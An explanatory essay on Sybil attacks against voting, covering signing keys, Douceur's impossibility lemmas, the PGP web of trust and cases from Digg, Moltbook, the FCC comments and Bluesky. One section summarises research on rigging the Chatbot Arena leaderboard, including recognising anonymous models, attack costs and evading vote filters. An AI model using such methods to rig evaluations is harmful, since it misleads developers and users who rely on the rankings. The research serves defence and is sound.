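# Sybil attacks on voting: why accounts and signing keys cannot be counted as people

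## What is a Sybil attack, and why is a key not a voter?

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities to gain influence that a system meant to spread over many parties. In an online vote, the identities are usually accounts or cryptographic keys. Someone who already has one can create twenty more and cast twenty-one votes, while everyone else casts one. The extra identities are called Sybils. The attack can work wherever a system counts things that people can make for themselves. It matters for voting in particular because each vote counted should come from a different person.

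An identifier is a label that a system can recognise again, such as an account name, an email address or a public key. The glossary in the digital identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines it as something that belongs to a single entity within a given context and that no other entity ever receives. Under this definition, one person can still have several identifiers. In the introduction to the guidelines, NIST accepts that a person can have several digital identities and that a service may not know who is behind any of them.

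An account pairs an identifier with some means of logging in, such as a password, and a login shows that whoever is at the keyboard controls the account. That is enough for most purposes. A webmail provider needs to know that today's user is the same as yesterday's. It doesn't need to know whether that user also has a second mailbox, but whoever runs an election does need to know whether a voter has a second account.

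### What a signature proves

Systems without a central operator generally use signing keys instead of passwords. A signing key is a secret number. The owner's computer uses it to calculate a matching public key, which the owner can show to anyone. *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) specifies how to do this in Ed25519, a common signature scheme. The computer generates 32 random bytes and runs them through a hash function (a scrambling function whose output looks random). It takes half of the output, fixes a few of its bits, and reads the result as a very large whole number, s. It then adds together s copies of B, a standard point on an elliptic curve, which is a kind of curve whose points can be added together. The resulting point, A = sB, fits into 32 bytes and is the public key. A computer can calculate A from s quickly. Recovering s from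 A is beyond any ordinary computer, though a large enough quantum computer could do it.

The computer doesn't contact anybody during this recipe, and there is no form, fee or waiting list. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) also allows signers to generate their own key pairs, and the owner of a pair can be a person, an organisation, a device or a running program.

Making a key also takes very little computation. Bernstein, Duif, Lange and colleagues (2017), in *Ed25519*, report that a four-core processor from about 2010 signs 109,000 messages per second, and that making a key takes only slightly longer than signing. At roughly 100,000 keys per second, one such computer could make a key for every living person in about a day.

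To sign a ballot M, the computer derives a one-off secret number r from the ballot and the unused half of the hash output, and computes the point R = rB. It hashes R, A and M together to get a number h, and computes S = r + hs, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed large prime. The signature is the pair R and S. Anyone can check it by testing whether SB = R + hA, though the standard multiplies both sides by eight. The test works because SB = rB + hsB, where rB is R and sB is A. If someone alters the ballot, h changes and the two sides no longer match. Without s, nobody has a practical way to find an S that passes.

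That test uses one signature, one message M and one public key A. A pass shows that whoever held the secret behind A signed M. A system can easily stop a key from voting twice, because both ballots would pass under the same key. If two ballots pass under different keys, the test shows that there are two keys, but not whether one person holds both. The numbers in the equation are the same whether the keys are on one person's laptop or on two people's phones.

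NIST separates the mathematical check of a signature from the assurance that a key belongs to the person who claims it. Without that assurance, anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The usual fix is a certificate, in which a trusted authority signs a statement tying a key to its owner. But a certificate doesn't show that the owner has no other key on the list, which an election requires. The authority must therefore also compare each applicant with everyone it has already accepted and reject repeats, which is much harder than tying a key to an owner.

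### An election among 100 people

Suppose a club of 100 members decides a question by signed ballot. Each member has one key, and the club accepts one validly signed ballot from any key. Sixty members vote yes and forty vote no. Before the vote closes, one of the forty generates 21 more keys and signs a no ballot with each. The result is now 61 to 60 for no.

An auditor checking the ballots finds 121 different public keys and 121 valid signatures. No key has voted twice, nobody has tampered with a ballot, and a recount again gives 61 to 60. The attacker broke no cryptography and used less than half a millisecond of computing time to make the keys and sign the ballots. An attacker needs one more key than the margin of defeat, so overcoming a margin of a million votes would take that old processor about twenty seconds.

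Even a cleverer auditor could not find the fraud from the ballots alone. Suppose a second club has 121 members, and 61 of them honestly vote no. Its ballot box also contains 121 different keys, 121 valid signatures and a result of 61 to 60. Keys look like random strings in either case, so the auditor can't tell the two boxes apart. Any test that uses only the ballots must therefore accept both results, including the fraudulent one, or reject both and take a victory away from 61 real people.

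The clubs differ in how many members they have, which the ballot box doesn't show. If everybody knows that the first club has 100 members, then 121 ballots prove that something went wrong, although nobody can tell which 21 of the 61 no votes to remove. But few elections have full turnout. In a club of 200 where 100 people voted, the 21 extra ballots would look like somewhat higher turnout. An open online poll has no membership figure to compare the ballots with.

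An organiser can look at other evidence, such as when each ballot arrived and from which network address. This catches careless attackers, but it is evidence about computers, not people. In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), the computer scientist Bryan Ford rules out network addresses, phone numbers and credit cards as stand-ins for people because anyone can readily buy more of them.

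### Inclusion, uniqueness and control

"One person, one vote" combines three conditions: every eligible person gets a vote (inclusion), nobody gets more than one (uniqueness), and each person decides their own vote (control). Any remedy for Sybil attacks has to meet all three, since it is easy to satisfy one by giving up another. For example, an election that admitted no voters would have no Sybils, but it would fail inclusion.

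Ford uses slightly different categories: inclusion, equality, security and privacy. Equality covers uniqueness and also requires that nobody be able to buy extra voting power. Control involves both security and privacy, because a voter loses control when someone else can use their key, or can watch or threaten them while they use it.

The conditions help distinguish a Sybil attack from other frauds that produce the same winner. Suppose the member on the losing side had stolen the keys of eleven yes voters and used them to vote no. The club would count 51 to 49 for no, with 100 ballots from the keys of 100 real people. This is account theft, which violates the condition of control, and its victims may notice that someone has voted in their place. If the member had instead paid those eleven people to vote no, the count would be the same, but there would be no victims to complain because the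 sellers agreed. A headcount would not expose either fraud, and remedies that only establish uniqueness do not prevent vote buying.

Ballot stuffing by officials is harder to distinguish from a Sybil attack. An official who counts unsigned paper ballots can slip in extra ones. Signatures make this difficult because the official does not have the members' secret keys, but an official who keeps the roll (the agreed list of identifiers entitled to vote) can add keys for members who do not exist. The resulting ballots look exactly like those of a Sybil attacker. Because an insider added the keys, stricter checks on applicants are useless, and somebody has to check the official.

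In the original example, all 100 members kept their votes and cast them as they wished, and only uniqueness failed. Ford observes that someone with several identities harms no individual, only the group, and only if each identity gets its own vote. No member of the club can point to a personal loss, which is one reason such attacks can go unreported. It is also a reason not to treat a second account as an offence in itself. People keep separate accounts for work, for a hobby, or for a part of their life they would rather not show colleagues.

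### How stricter checks shut people out

Demanding proof that each voter is a different person can remove Sybils, but it can also exclude real voters, and each wrongly excluded voter distorts the count by as much as a Sybil does. Suppose the club asks for a passport. The 21 invented voters disappear, but so do 21 of the 60 yes voters, who have no passport. The result is now 40 to 39 for no, so the minority wins again, this time without cheating.

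Ford lists undocumented migrants, the homeless, refugees and stateless people among those whom document checks exclude. People also lose their papers to fire and theft, so governments need a procedure for such cases, and it has to rely partly on the applicant's word. Fraudsters can use that procedure too. Making it stricter keeps out some fraudsters, but also some people who really did lose their papers.

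Biometrics are harder to lose than identity papers, but biometric checks make more errors as the electorate grows. India's Aadhaar programme has registered more than a billion people by their irises and fingerprints. To find duplicates, the system must compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. Ford calculates that if an iris scanner wrongly declares a match once in 100,000 comparisons, an honest newcomer to a database of a billion will match about 10,000 strangers. Aadhaar therefore combines two irises with ten fingerprints and flags a newcomer only when enough of them match. Someone has to choose that threshold. A low one gets honest people flagged as duplicates, but a high one lets a fraudster register again with only some of the measurements changed. The errors also fall unevenly, because hard manual work wears away fingerprints.

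### From pseudospoofing to Sybil

People argued about this problem well before it was called a Sybil attack. In October 1993 a member of the Cypherpunks mailing list, whose subscribers promoted cryptography to protect privacy, asked how anyone could be sure that each address on the list belonged to a different person. Detweiler (1993), in *on the CYPHERPUNKS, PSEUDOSPOOFING, and POISON*, coined the word "pseudospoofing" for misleading others into thinking that an identity is unique when it is not, and called the idea of "one man one vote" sacred. Detweiler wanted a rule that each member could have at most one anonymous identity, and could not use a "real" one alongside it.

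Most of the replies, which Detweiler reposted, were mockery. One member signed with the names of several other members and Chairman Mao. But some replies were serious. Eric Hughes, a founder of the list, wrote, "That which can never be enforced should not be prohibited." Hughes added that anyone who wanted several cryptographic pseudonyms would be able to have them, and that making this possible was a main goal of the group's software. Timothy May disliked the idea of state registries of "legal persons" and preferred to put up with occasional trouble from pseudonyms, but planned to read up on proposals for "is-a-person" credentials. Nick Szabo asked whether a forum and a voting booth might be different things.

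Szabo's question was the best reply to Detweiler, but it doesn't apply to voting. Readers of a discussion can weigh an argument on its merits whether one person makes it or ten, while the result of a vote depends only on how many votes each side gets. Hughes was right that the rule was unenforceable on a mailing list. For a vote, that is a reason to stop counting addresses, but it doesn't settle what to count instead.

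The current term dates from 2002, when John Douceur's paper *The Sybil Attack* credited it to Brian Zill, a colleague at Microsoft Research. It refers to *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer computer systems, not voting. In these systems, users' machines serve one another without a central server, and a file is often stored on several machines so that losing one does no harm. If a single machine poses as all of them, it holds every copy. Douceur calls the machine an entity and each of its personas an identity. He remarks that earlier research had mostly concerned whether an identity persists and resists forgery, with little attention to whether two identities are distinct. A public key works very well for persistence and resistance to forgery, but it doesn't show whether two identities belong to different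 entities. Douceur proved that, without a central authority, strangers cannot establish this except under unrealistic assumptions.

Methods for keeping Sybils out fall into three groups. Social-graph methods map who knows or trusts whom, in the hope that invented people will have few ties to real ones. Scarce-resource methods base voting power on something that takes money or effort to obtain, such as computing power or a currency deposit. Human-verification methods try to confirm that each voter is a living person who has not registered before, by checking identity documents, using biometrics or having everyone appear in person at the same time.

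## What happens in practice when accounts are counted as votes?

Digg is a news site that orders links by its users' votes. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought the brand back in 2025 and opened a new version to the public on January 14, 2026. TechSpot reported that it closed on March 14. *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next*, Digg's closing statement, largely blamed automated accounts. As soon as the site opened, staff saw spammers pointing out that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. Staff banned tens of thousands of accounts, using their own tools and those of outside vendors, but still could not trust the votes.

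The figure is the number of banned accounts, not the number of fake votes. One spammer may have held a thousand of the accounts or only one, some may never have voted, and some may have belonged to real people whom the tools flagged by mistake. The figure also doesn't measure how many fake accounts remained.

Digg gave a second reason for closing, the difficulty of finding "product-market fit", meaning a product that enough people want. Slashdot also listed the struggle to gain traction alongside the bots. The two problems probably made each other worse. On a quiet site where a popular link gets 15 honest votes, 16 fake accounts can outvote it, while on a busy site it might take thousands. Fake activity also gives real users a reason to leave. Digg had some interest in blaming outside causes for closing the product after two months, so its account is good evidence that bots can overwhelm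 a voting site's moderators but weak evidence that they caused the closure.

### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents (programs that use a language model to act on someone's behalf). It drew wide attention at the end of January 2026. The agents post, comment and vote on one another's posts, and the votes count toward a score called karma. The site advertised 1.5 million registered agents.

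*Hacking Moltbook*, a security review by the company Wiz, describes how its researchers, browsing the site like ordinary visitors, found a key in the public code that gave access to the entire database. The database held records for about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register, so a short program could have added millions more agents. The site also had no way to check that an agent was an AI. Gal Nagli of Wiz, whom Fortune (2026) quoted, called the network "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

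A researcher also said at the time that a single agent had registered 500,000 accounts, though Wiz's report doesn't include this claim. If true, one program created a third of the advertised agents, and the other owners had about 59 agents each, not 88. Even 17,000 may overstate the number of people, because an owner record is also just an account.

Owning 88 agents broke no rule on Moltbook and isn't an attack in itself. It becomes a problem when readers mistake the agents' votes for the views of 88 independent parties. The exposed key allowed writing as well as reading, so an outsider could have cheated more easily by changing the site's records without registering anything. Wiz confirmed this by editing a live post. Moltbook's team closed the holes in several rounds, within about three hours of Wiz's first message. Those repairs protected the database, but Wiz's timeline includes no new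 limit on registrations.

### Eighteen million fake comments

The votes at Digg and Moltbook affected little more than the order of items on a page. The stakes were higher in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. A comment carries less weight than a vote, because an agency has to consider the comments it receives but doesn't have to side with the majority. Both sides still tried to win by having more comments in their favor.

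In May 2021, New York Attorney General Letitia James reported after an investigation that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments the FCC received were fake. The fakes came mainly from two sources (Arbel, 2021).

Broadband for America, a coalition of large internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on net neutrality, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). That is about 50 cents per comment. The coalition hired six lead generators, firms that collect people's details for marketers, to persuade real people to comment by offering prizes such as gift cards. Instead, the FCC received comments in the names of people who had never agreed to them. The same campaign sent half a million fake letters to Congress, according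 to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments on FCC’s Net Neutrality* (2021).

On the other side, one college student in California who supported net neutrality submitted 7.7 million fake comments. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* gives a total of 9.3 million fake comments for that side. Together with the industry's 8.5 million, that makes 17.8 million, or nearly all the fakes.

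So the two frauds nearly cancelled each other out, but the totals still showed almost nothing about what the roughly four million people who had written honestly wanted.

The student's comments were a simple Sybil attack, with one person posing as millions. The industry's campaign also impersonated real people. Fox Business' *'Secret campaign' used thousands of New Yorkers' identities without consent* reported that the campaign used the identities of millions of consumers. An agency that checked each name against a register of residents would have caught invented names but could have accepted many of these real ones. To stop them, it would have had to check whether the person named had sent the comment.

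The investigators reported more than three years after the repeal. Three of the suppliers, the lead generators Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed in 2021 to pay $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. Three more settled in 2023 for $615,000, of which LCX and its principals owed $500,000, Ifficient $85,000 and Lead ID $30,000, according to Insurance Journal's *3 Companies Fined for Millions of Fake Comments to FCC* (2023). Lead ID had also fabricated more than half a million responses to federal and state officials for other campaigns between 2017 and 2019, so the practice was evidently not limited to the FCC case. Such penalties may deter a registered company, but they are less of a threat to an anonymous person using a script.

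### How many votes move an AI leaderboard?

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A high rank brings publicity, customers and funding, so a developer has a motive to cheat.

The site turns these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. If models A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is e^a / (e^a + e^b). Equal scores give each model a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring model about 73%. The site picks the scores that best fit all the votes together, so each score depends on the others. A vote between B and C changes their scores, which can change A's rank even though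 A wasn't in that contest.

Several teams have worked out how many dishonest votes it would take to change the site's ranking. They ran their attacks on copies of its published data, so the real ranking was not affected. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) both used copies containing about 1.7 million votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used about 100,000 votes, and *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) used 57,477.

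| Simulation | Dishonest or added votes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 696 | Second place to first |
| Huang and colleagues | 3,127 | Fifth place to first |
| Huang and colleagues | 381 | Up four places from near the bottom |
| Min and colleagues | 20,000 | Up about ten places |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Under 2,000 | Up two or three places |
| Oyarhoseini and colleagues | 9 | A different model in first place |

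The rows don't all measure the same thing. Huang's team counted a vote only when the favoured model came up and the attacker voted on it. The site has well over a hundred models, so this is rare, and the 696 votes required about 45,000 visits to the voting page, most of which ended without a vote. Min's team counted every contest, and exploited the way each vote affects every score. They report that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, though gaining ten places took 20,000.

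An attacker also has to work out which unnamed model wrote each answer, but this proved to be a weak barrier. Huang's team could recognise a chosen model more than 95% of the time.

The very small numbers of votes needed to change the leader reflect a close race at least as much as an insecure site. Oyarhoseini and colleagues got the figure of nine votes by searching the whole dataset for the additions that would matter most, which an ordinary cheat cannot do as precisely. Nine were enough even when the existing scores decided who won each added contest, so the added votes were not dishonest. The top two models were practically tied. In three of the six other datasets they tried, no set of added votes up to 5% of the total changed the leader. When they required a lead larger than the statistical error, the number of changes needed rose about thirteenfold on average. *Dropping Just a Handful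 of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) similarly reports that removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top of the ranking.

Fleisig and colleagues also tried duplicating candidates instead of voters. To promote one model, they entered ten copies of another that tended to lose to it and beat its rivals. One promoted model rose from 19th place to 4th, although gains of one to seven places were more common. Checking that every voter is a different person would not prevent this attack.

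### Defending the leaderboard

Huang and colleagues wrote the price of an attack as a sum:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × (cost of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + (cost of recognising the models)

Here N is the number of actions the attacker needs, m is the number each account can take before the site blocks it, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. On a site with no defences, one account is enough and each action costs almost nothing, so nearly all the cost is in the last term, which the team estimated at $440. The real site, however, already had some protection against bots.

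Each defence changes one of the terms. Requiring a login with an email address or phone number raises the cost of each account. A rate limit lowers m. If the site allowed 100 actions per account, the 45,000 visits would take 450 accounts. A CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be hard for programs) raises the cost of each action. So would refusing to count prompts that someone has used before, which the team estimated would cost an attacker about $2.20 per new prompt. Moving from second place to first would then cost roughly $99,000 if every visit needs a new prompt, but only about $1,500 if just the votes do, which a company promoting its model could easily afford.

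The other approach is to look for suspicious voters. Huang's team compared each user's choices with those of typical users. The test caught attackers who voted at random when their favourite wasn't involved, but missed those who followed the public ranking. The team then tried publishing a slightly scrambled ranking so that they could detect anyone who copied it. More scrambling caught more attackers but gave honest readers a worse ranking.

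Min's team tested three defences. Suspending users who kept entering the same choice removed 80% of the gain from the crudest attack. A test for abnormal voting patterns worked until the attacker mixed in some ordinary votes, which cut detection to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15%. The last defence threw out individual votes that went strongly against the expected result. Even at its strictest setting, it only reduced the gain from the better attacks from nine or ten places to six or seven. It also discards votes from honest people who prefer the underdog, so it protects the ranking partly by ignoring people who disagree with it.

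All the tests of individual users are weaker when one attacker can spread votes over many accounts. Huang's team thought it was almost impossible to completely stop a rich attacker, who could hire real people to vote.

The operator took the problem seriously. Both teams had warned it by September 2024, months before they published. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older document, names Sybil attacks as a security concern and mentions plans for optional logins. According to Huang and colleagues, the site already used bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users, and was adding CAPTCHAs and logins. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records later changes. In July 2025 the operator strengthened two existing filters. One limits how many votes on very common prompts count towards the ranking, which removes about 10% of all votes. The other discards conversations in which users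 try to make a model reveal its name, under 4% of the total. In September 2025 the operator added a filter against users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently, which barely changed the rankings.

That last result is mildly reassuring, but only about votes that the filters can recognise. New models remain clearly vulnerable. In simulations by Huang's team, models with few votes were much easier to move in the ranking. Arena (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and typically waits for more. The operator told Huang's team in 2025 that it knew of no attempt to rig the ranking.

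### A trap for fake followers

Bluesky is a social network whose users can keep their accounts on servers that other people run. In autumn 2026 a Dutch organisation, Post-X Society, left such a server open to anyone as a honeypot, a trap to see who would come. Its *BlueSky botnet buster* (2026) reports that 223 fake accounts registered in two months, all with usernames made up of a name followed by digits. None of them posted anything, but each followed about 36 other accounts on average, often the same ones.

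That makes about 8,000 follows. A follow is a kind of vote, since people take a large following as a sign that an account is genuine or worth hearing. The accounts that gained followers included one posing as a US political commentator, another posing as a Texas senator, and a "recovery expert" who offered help to people whose accounts had been hacked. Post-X Society could see everything the fake accounts did, because it ran the server, but it did not find out who had made them or whether the accounts they followed had paid for the service.

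Registrations rose from about 7 a week in early September to 53 a week in November. The trade may have been growing, or more of its operators may simply have found the open server. By the time of the report in late November, Bluesky had banned 167 of the 223 accounts, and the other 56 remained.

### What detected cases can show

The frauds on Moltbook, at the FCC and on Bluesky all came to light through information other than the totals. Wiz had the owners' records, the Attorney General had investigators, and Post-X Society had its own server. This fits the example of the two clubs with matching ballot boxes. The known cases are therefore those where somebody happened to have a second source of information and chose to publish what it showed.

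Such cases prove that an attack is possible. They also set a minimum, since at least one public consultation received nearly 18 million fake comments. They cannot show how common attacks are, because the number detected depends on both how many there were and what share was caught, and that share is almost always unknown.

Bluesky's own figures are not a reliable measure of Sybil attacks. Hong, a reporter for DigitalToday, wrote in May 2026 that the company had deleted 8,526 accounts linked to state influence campaigns in a year, and that the pace in 2026 was about double that of 2025. The pace may have risen because there were more attacks or because moderators got better at finding them. Many of the deleted accounts were also existing ones that the campaigns had hijacked, which is theft rather than a Sybil attack, so the total is an even poorer measure of invented users.

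The honeypot is unusual because it supplies a detection rate, 75%. It would be a mistake to apply that rate elsewhere, because these accounts shared a server and a naming pattern, which probably made them easy to find. An attacker who used varied names, posted occasionally and spread the accounts over many servers would be less likely to be detected. Detected cases therefore over-represent careless attackers, and a defence that would have stopped all of them might still fail against a more patient one.

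An absence of known cases is also hard to interpret. Arena's operator knew of no rigging in 2025, but that would also be true if rigging had gone unnoticed. To find out how many of its voters were Sybils, a site would have to pick accounts at random and establish who was behind each one, which it could do only if it already had a reliable way to tell strangers apart.

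## Can strangers prove they are distinct without an authority?

Douceur argued that strangers cannot prove they are distinct without an authority, except under unrealistic assumptions. His argument consists of a simple model and four lemmas (small theorems that support a larger conclusion), whose proofs he called "nearly trivial".

### A model that favours the defender

In the model, entities see only one another's identities, and an identity can be as simple as a hash of a public key. Correct entities follow the rules, and each presents one identity. Faulty entities may do anything their resources allow, including presenting extra identities. A correct entity must decide which identities to accept, and ideally it would accept exactly one from each entity.

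In the model, entities communicate only by broadcasting. Every message reaches all other entities within a fixed time, though messages may arrive in a different order. No entity can break the cryptography. No direct cables connect pairs of entities, because the receiver would then already know that a separate party was at the other end.

This model assumes that messages always arrive and that attackers cannot flood the network to block honest users, so an attacker has to win with extra identities alone. An attack that succeeds under these conditions also succeeds on a real network, where the attacker can exploit lost messages and flooding as well. Generous assumptions therefore strengthen an impossibility result. A proof that a defence works would have to assume conditions at least as hostile as those on real networks.

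An entity could learn about strangers from a trusted agency, its own tests, or other entities. Douceur considers the case with no trusted agency. His Lemmas 1 and 2 cover testing, and Lemmas 3 and 4 cover accepting a new identity because already accepted identities vouch for it.

### Testing strangers directly

Two strangers can convince a third that they are different people only by doing something that one person could not do alone. A test must therefore use up some resource, but the honest participant with the least of that resource must still be able to pass.

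By Lemma 1, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can present ρ identities, rounded down. If ρ is 40, the attacker has the combined resources of forty of the weakest participants. Each of those forty could pass the test once, so the attacker can pass it forty times. If the club of 100 members that voted 60 to 40 had required a puzzle with each ballot, set so that the slowest laptop could just solve it in time, one no voter with a machine forty times as fast as that laptop could have cast forty ballots, and the no side would have won by 79 to 60.

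The lemma only guarantees that the attacker gets at least forty identities. To hold the attacker to forty, the tester needs a test that measures the resource properly, and Douceur describes three:

- **Communication.** The tester broadcasts a call for identities and accepts only the replies that arrive within a set interval. An attacker can send only as many as their connection will carry.
- **Storage.** The tester sends each identity a large block of data that nobody can compress, then asks for small excerpts. Someone claiming forty identities has to keep forty blocks.
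- **Computing.** The tester picks a large random number y. The identity must find x and z such that the hash of x, y and z joined together ends in n zero bits. Trial and error is the only method. With n = 20 it takes about a million tries on average, but the tester can check the answer with one hash.

The random y stops anyone from starting early. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains that without such a safeguard, an attacker could prepare as many identities in advance as time allowed.

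In practice, ρ can be far greater than 40. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Identity Creation*, estimate that a graphics card computes hashes about 3,500 times as fast as one core of a laptop processor, and a Bitcoin-mining machine about 65 million times as fast. If 10,000 honest participants each solved one hash puzzle on one core, an attacker with one graphics card would hold 26% of all identities, and one with ten cards 78%. Harder puzzles don't help, because they slow everyone down by the same factor and eventually shut out the slowest laptops.

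Those figures assume that everyone takes the test at the same time. Lemma 2 shows that if the tester takes newcomers one after another, an attacker can pass, free the machine and come back under another name, without limit. With a ten-second puzzle, even the weakest machine can collect 8,640 identities a day. Any one-off test at registration has this flaw, since people don't all sign up at once.

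Testing storage partly solves this problem, because the tester can keep asking for excerpts for as long as an identity remains a member. An attacker who has deleted old blocks to make room for new ones will eventually fail. However, the test works only if the blocks fill most of a participant's disk, which leaves little room for anything else. Douceur suggests that the blocks could hold useful data, encrypted with a different key for each identity so that no two are alike.

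### Letting accepted identities vouch

A single participant would struggle to test a million strangers at once. Participants could share the work by accepting any newcomer vouched for by q identities that have already been accepted.

Lemma 3 shows that colluding attackers can use this rule to get any number of invented participants accepted without a test. Suppose q is 3, and three attackers each get one identity accepted in the normal way. They can then vouch for a fourth participant who doesn't exist, then a fifth, and so on.

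Fewer than three attackers can do the same if they have enough resources. The lemma's alternative condition is that f colluders together have at least the resources of q + f of the weakest participants. With q = 3, two colluders need five times the resources of the weakest participant. By Lemma 1, each can present as many identities as their resources allow, rounded down. Rounding removes less than one identity from each colluder's total, so together they can present more than 5 − 2 = 3 identities, which is enough to start vouching. A lone attacker needs four times the weakest participant's resources. Raising q to 100 increases that only to 101 times, which someone with a graphics card can easily supply if the test is a hash puzzle.

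Lemma 4 is more surprising, because the attacker needs no accomplices or special equipment. Suppose 300 honest participants test newcomers, each at a time of their own choosing, and q is again 3. The attacker divides them into 100 groups of three, presents one identity to the first group, passes its tests, and then moves on to the next group with a new identity. By the end, 100 identities have three honest vouchers each. In general, the attacker can obtain as many identities as the number of honest participants divided by q, rounded down, so a larger system gives the attacker more identities, and one with three million honest participants would give a million.

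To prevent this, all the validators have to run their tests at the same time, so an honest newcomer faces 300 tests at once. Communication tests are easy to combine in the model, since one broadcast reply reaches every validator. Storage tests may be impossible to combine, because space filled for one validator is unavailable to the rest.

A newcomer can solve all the validators' puzzles at once by joining their 300 random numbers into one string, adding a number w at the end, and trying different values of w until the hash of the whole string ends in enough zeros. Each validator finds its own y in the string and treats the text before it as x and the text after it as z. If an attacker used this method to answer one validator's puzzles for several fake identities, that validator would receive the same string more than once and could reject every copy.

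Suppose the validators manage to limit every attacker to g identities. According to Douceur, a system that can survive a fraction φ of bad identities can then survive only a fraction φ/g of bad entities. Many protocols that computers use to agree on a shared record can fail once a third of the participants misbehave. If g is 40, the formula lowers that limit from 1 entity in 3 to 1 in 120. The formula is somewhat pessimistic because it leaves the attackers' extra identities out of the total. Including them gives a limit of 1 in 81. Douceur accepted that some systems could tolerate this reduction.

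A system can rely on tests and vouching without an authority only if participants have nearly equal resources, everyone validates all identities simultaneously, and a newcomer needs more vouchers than there are faulty entities in the whole system. Douceur's lemmas prove what goes wrong when one of these conditions fails. He judged, but did not prove, that no large system can meet them. Hardware figures strongly support this judgement for hash puzzles, but it is less certain for other resources. For example, people differ much less in how much attention they have than in computing power, and tests that everyone takes at the same hour rely on this.

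*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, by Levine, Shields and Margolin, sorted 90 papers that mentioned the problem. About half either recommended a certifying authority or offered no solution. The survey points out that Douceur never explained how an authority would ensure each person got only one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person.

### The web of trust

PGP, a program for encrypting and signing email, lets users certify one another's keys. If Bob has checked that a key belongs to Alice, he signs it, and people who trust Bob can then accept it. In GnuPG, a free program that works the same way, the *marginals-needed* setting is the number of partly trusted people who must sign a key before the program accepts it, which is three by default. This number is q in Douceur's Lemma 3, so three partly trusted users who collude can get any number of invented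 people accepted by someone who trusts them.

Even if nobody colludes, one person can still get several valid keys. O'Reilly's *Trust, Validity, and Authority* defines a valid key as one that belongs to the person who claims it. Alice could make five keys, take each to a different gathering, show the same passport and collect honest signatures on all five. All five keys would be valid because they all belong to her.

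In 2014, Richard Klafter and Eric Swanson copied the web of trust's "strong set", a large group of keys all connected to one another through chains of signatures. For every key in the set, they made a new key with the same short label, which took a graphics card about four seconds per key, according to Evil32's *Check Your GPG Fingerprints*. The abstract of their DEF CON talk, *Check Your Fingerprints* (2014), says the copies had matching signatures too. Someone later uploaded the whole collection to the public key servers.

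Anyone could still tell a copy from its original by comparing the full fingerprints, but not by comparing the pattern of signatures, which the copies could reproduce. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved a general version of this point about reputation scores. As Levine and colleagues explain, if a score depends only on the shape of the trust network, an attacker can copy the whole network and give one of the fakes a score as good as any original's. Some scores that start from particular trusted members resist the attack, according to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026).

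Richter (2016) made the practical case for the web of trust in a discussion of the fake keys. Richter had a chain of signatures leading to a colleague's real key but none leading to the fake, because nobody whom Richter trusted had signed a key from the copied set. This is a good defence of PGP for email, where each user can choose whom to trust at the start. An election needs one roll for everybody, so the voters would first have to agree on a starting point. (Defences based on random walks through social networks face the same question.)

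The Linux kernel developers use a system of signed keys with Linus Torvalds, the head maintainer, as its root. *Kernel developer PGP keyring* requires a chain of signatures from every key back to him. *Getting a kernel.org account* tells applicants to have their key signed by at least two people who already hold accounts, and administrators decide whether to issue the account. The system seems reasonable for its purpose, which is to recognise trusted contributors, not to count people. But because it relies on a root and on administrators, it isn't an example of strangers managing without an authority.

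The web of trust also takes a lot of work to maintain. According to LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, one Linux Foundation director maintains the keys by hand, which would be hard to justify for the foundation's hundreds of other projects. The web is also useful only if everyone can see who signed whose key, and some developers have reasons to keep their relationships private. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, October 2026) proposed replacing it with a system that would let developers prove they are real people without revealing those relationships.

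### Hidden authorities

Some systems that seem to distinguish strangers without an authority take their identities from something an outside organisation controls. Douceur's examples include CFS, a shared storage system that identified each machine partly by a hash of its IP address. Although CFS issued no certificates, it relied on ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, to keep them scarce. EMBASSY used cryptographic keys built into hardware, so its users relied on Wave Systems, the company behind it.

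A designer who doesn't notice such a dependence may not notice when it fails. The outside organisation can change its rules for reasons unrelated to Sybils. Douceur pointed to a proposed privacy feature of IPv6, the newer version of internet addressing, that would have removed much of the central allocation that CFS relied on.

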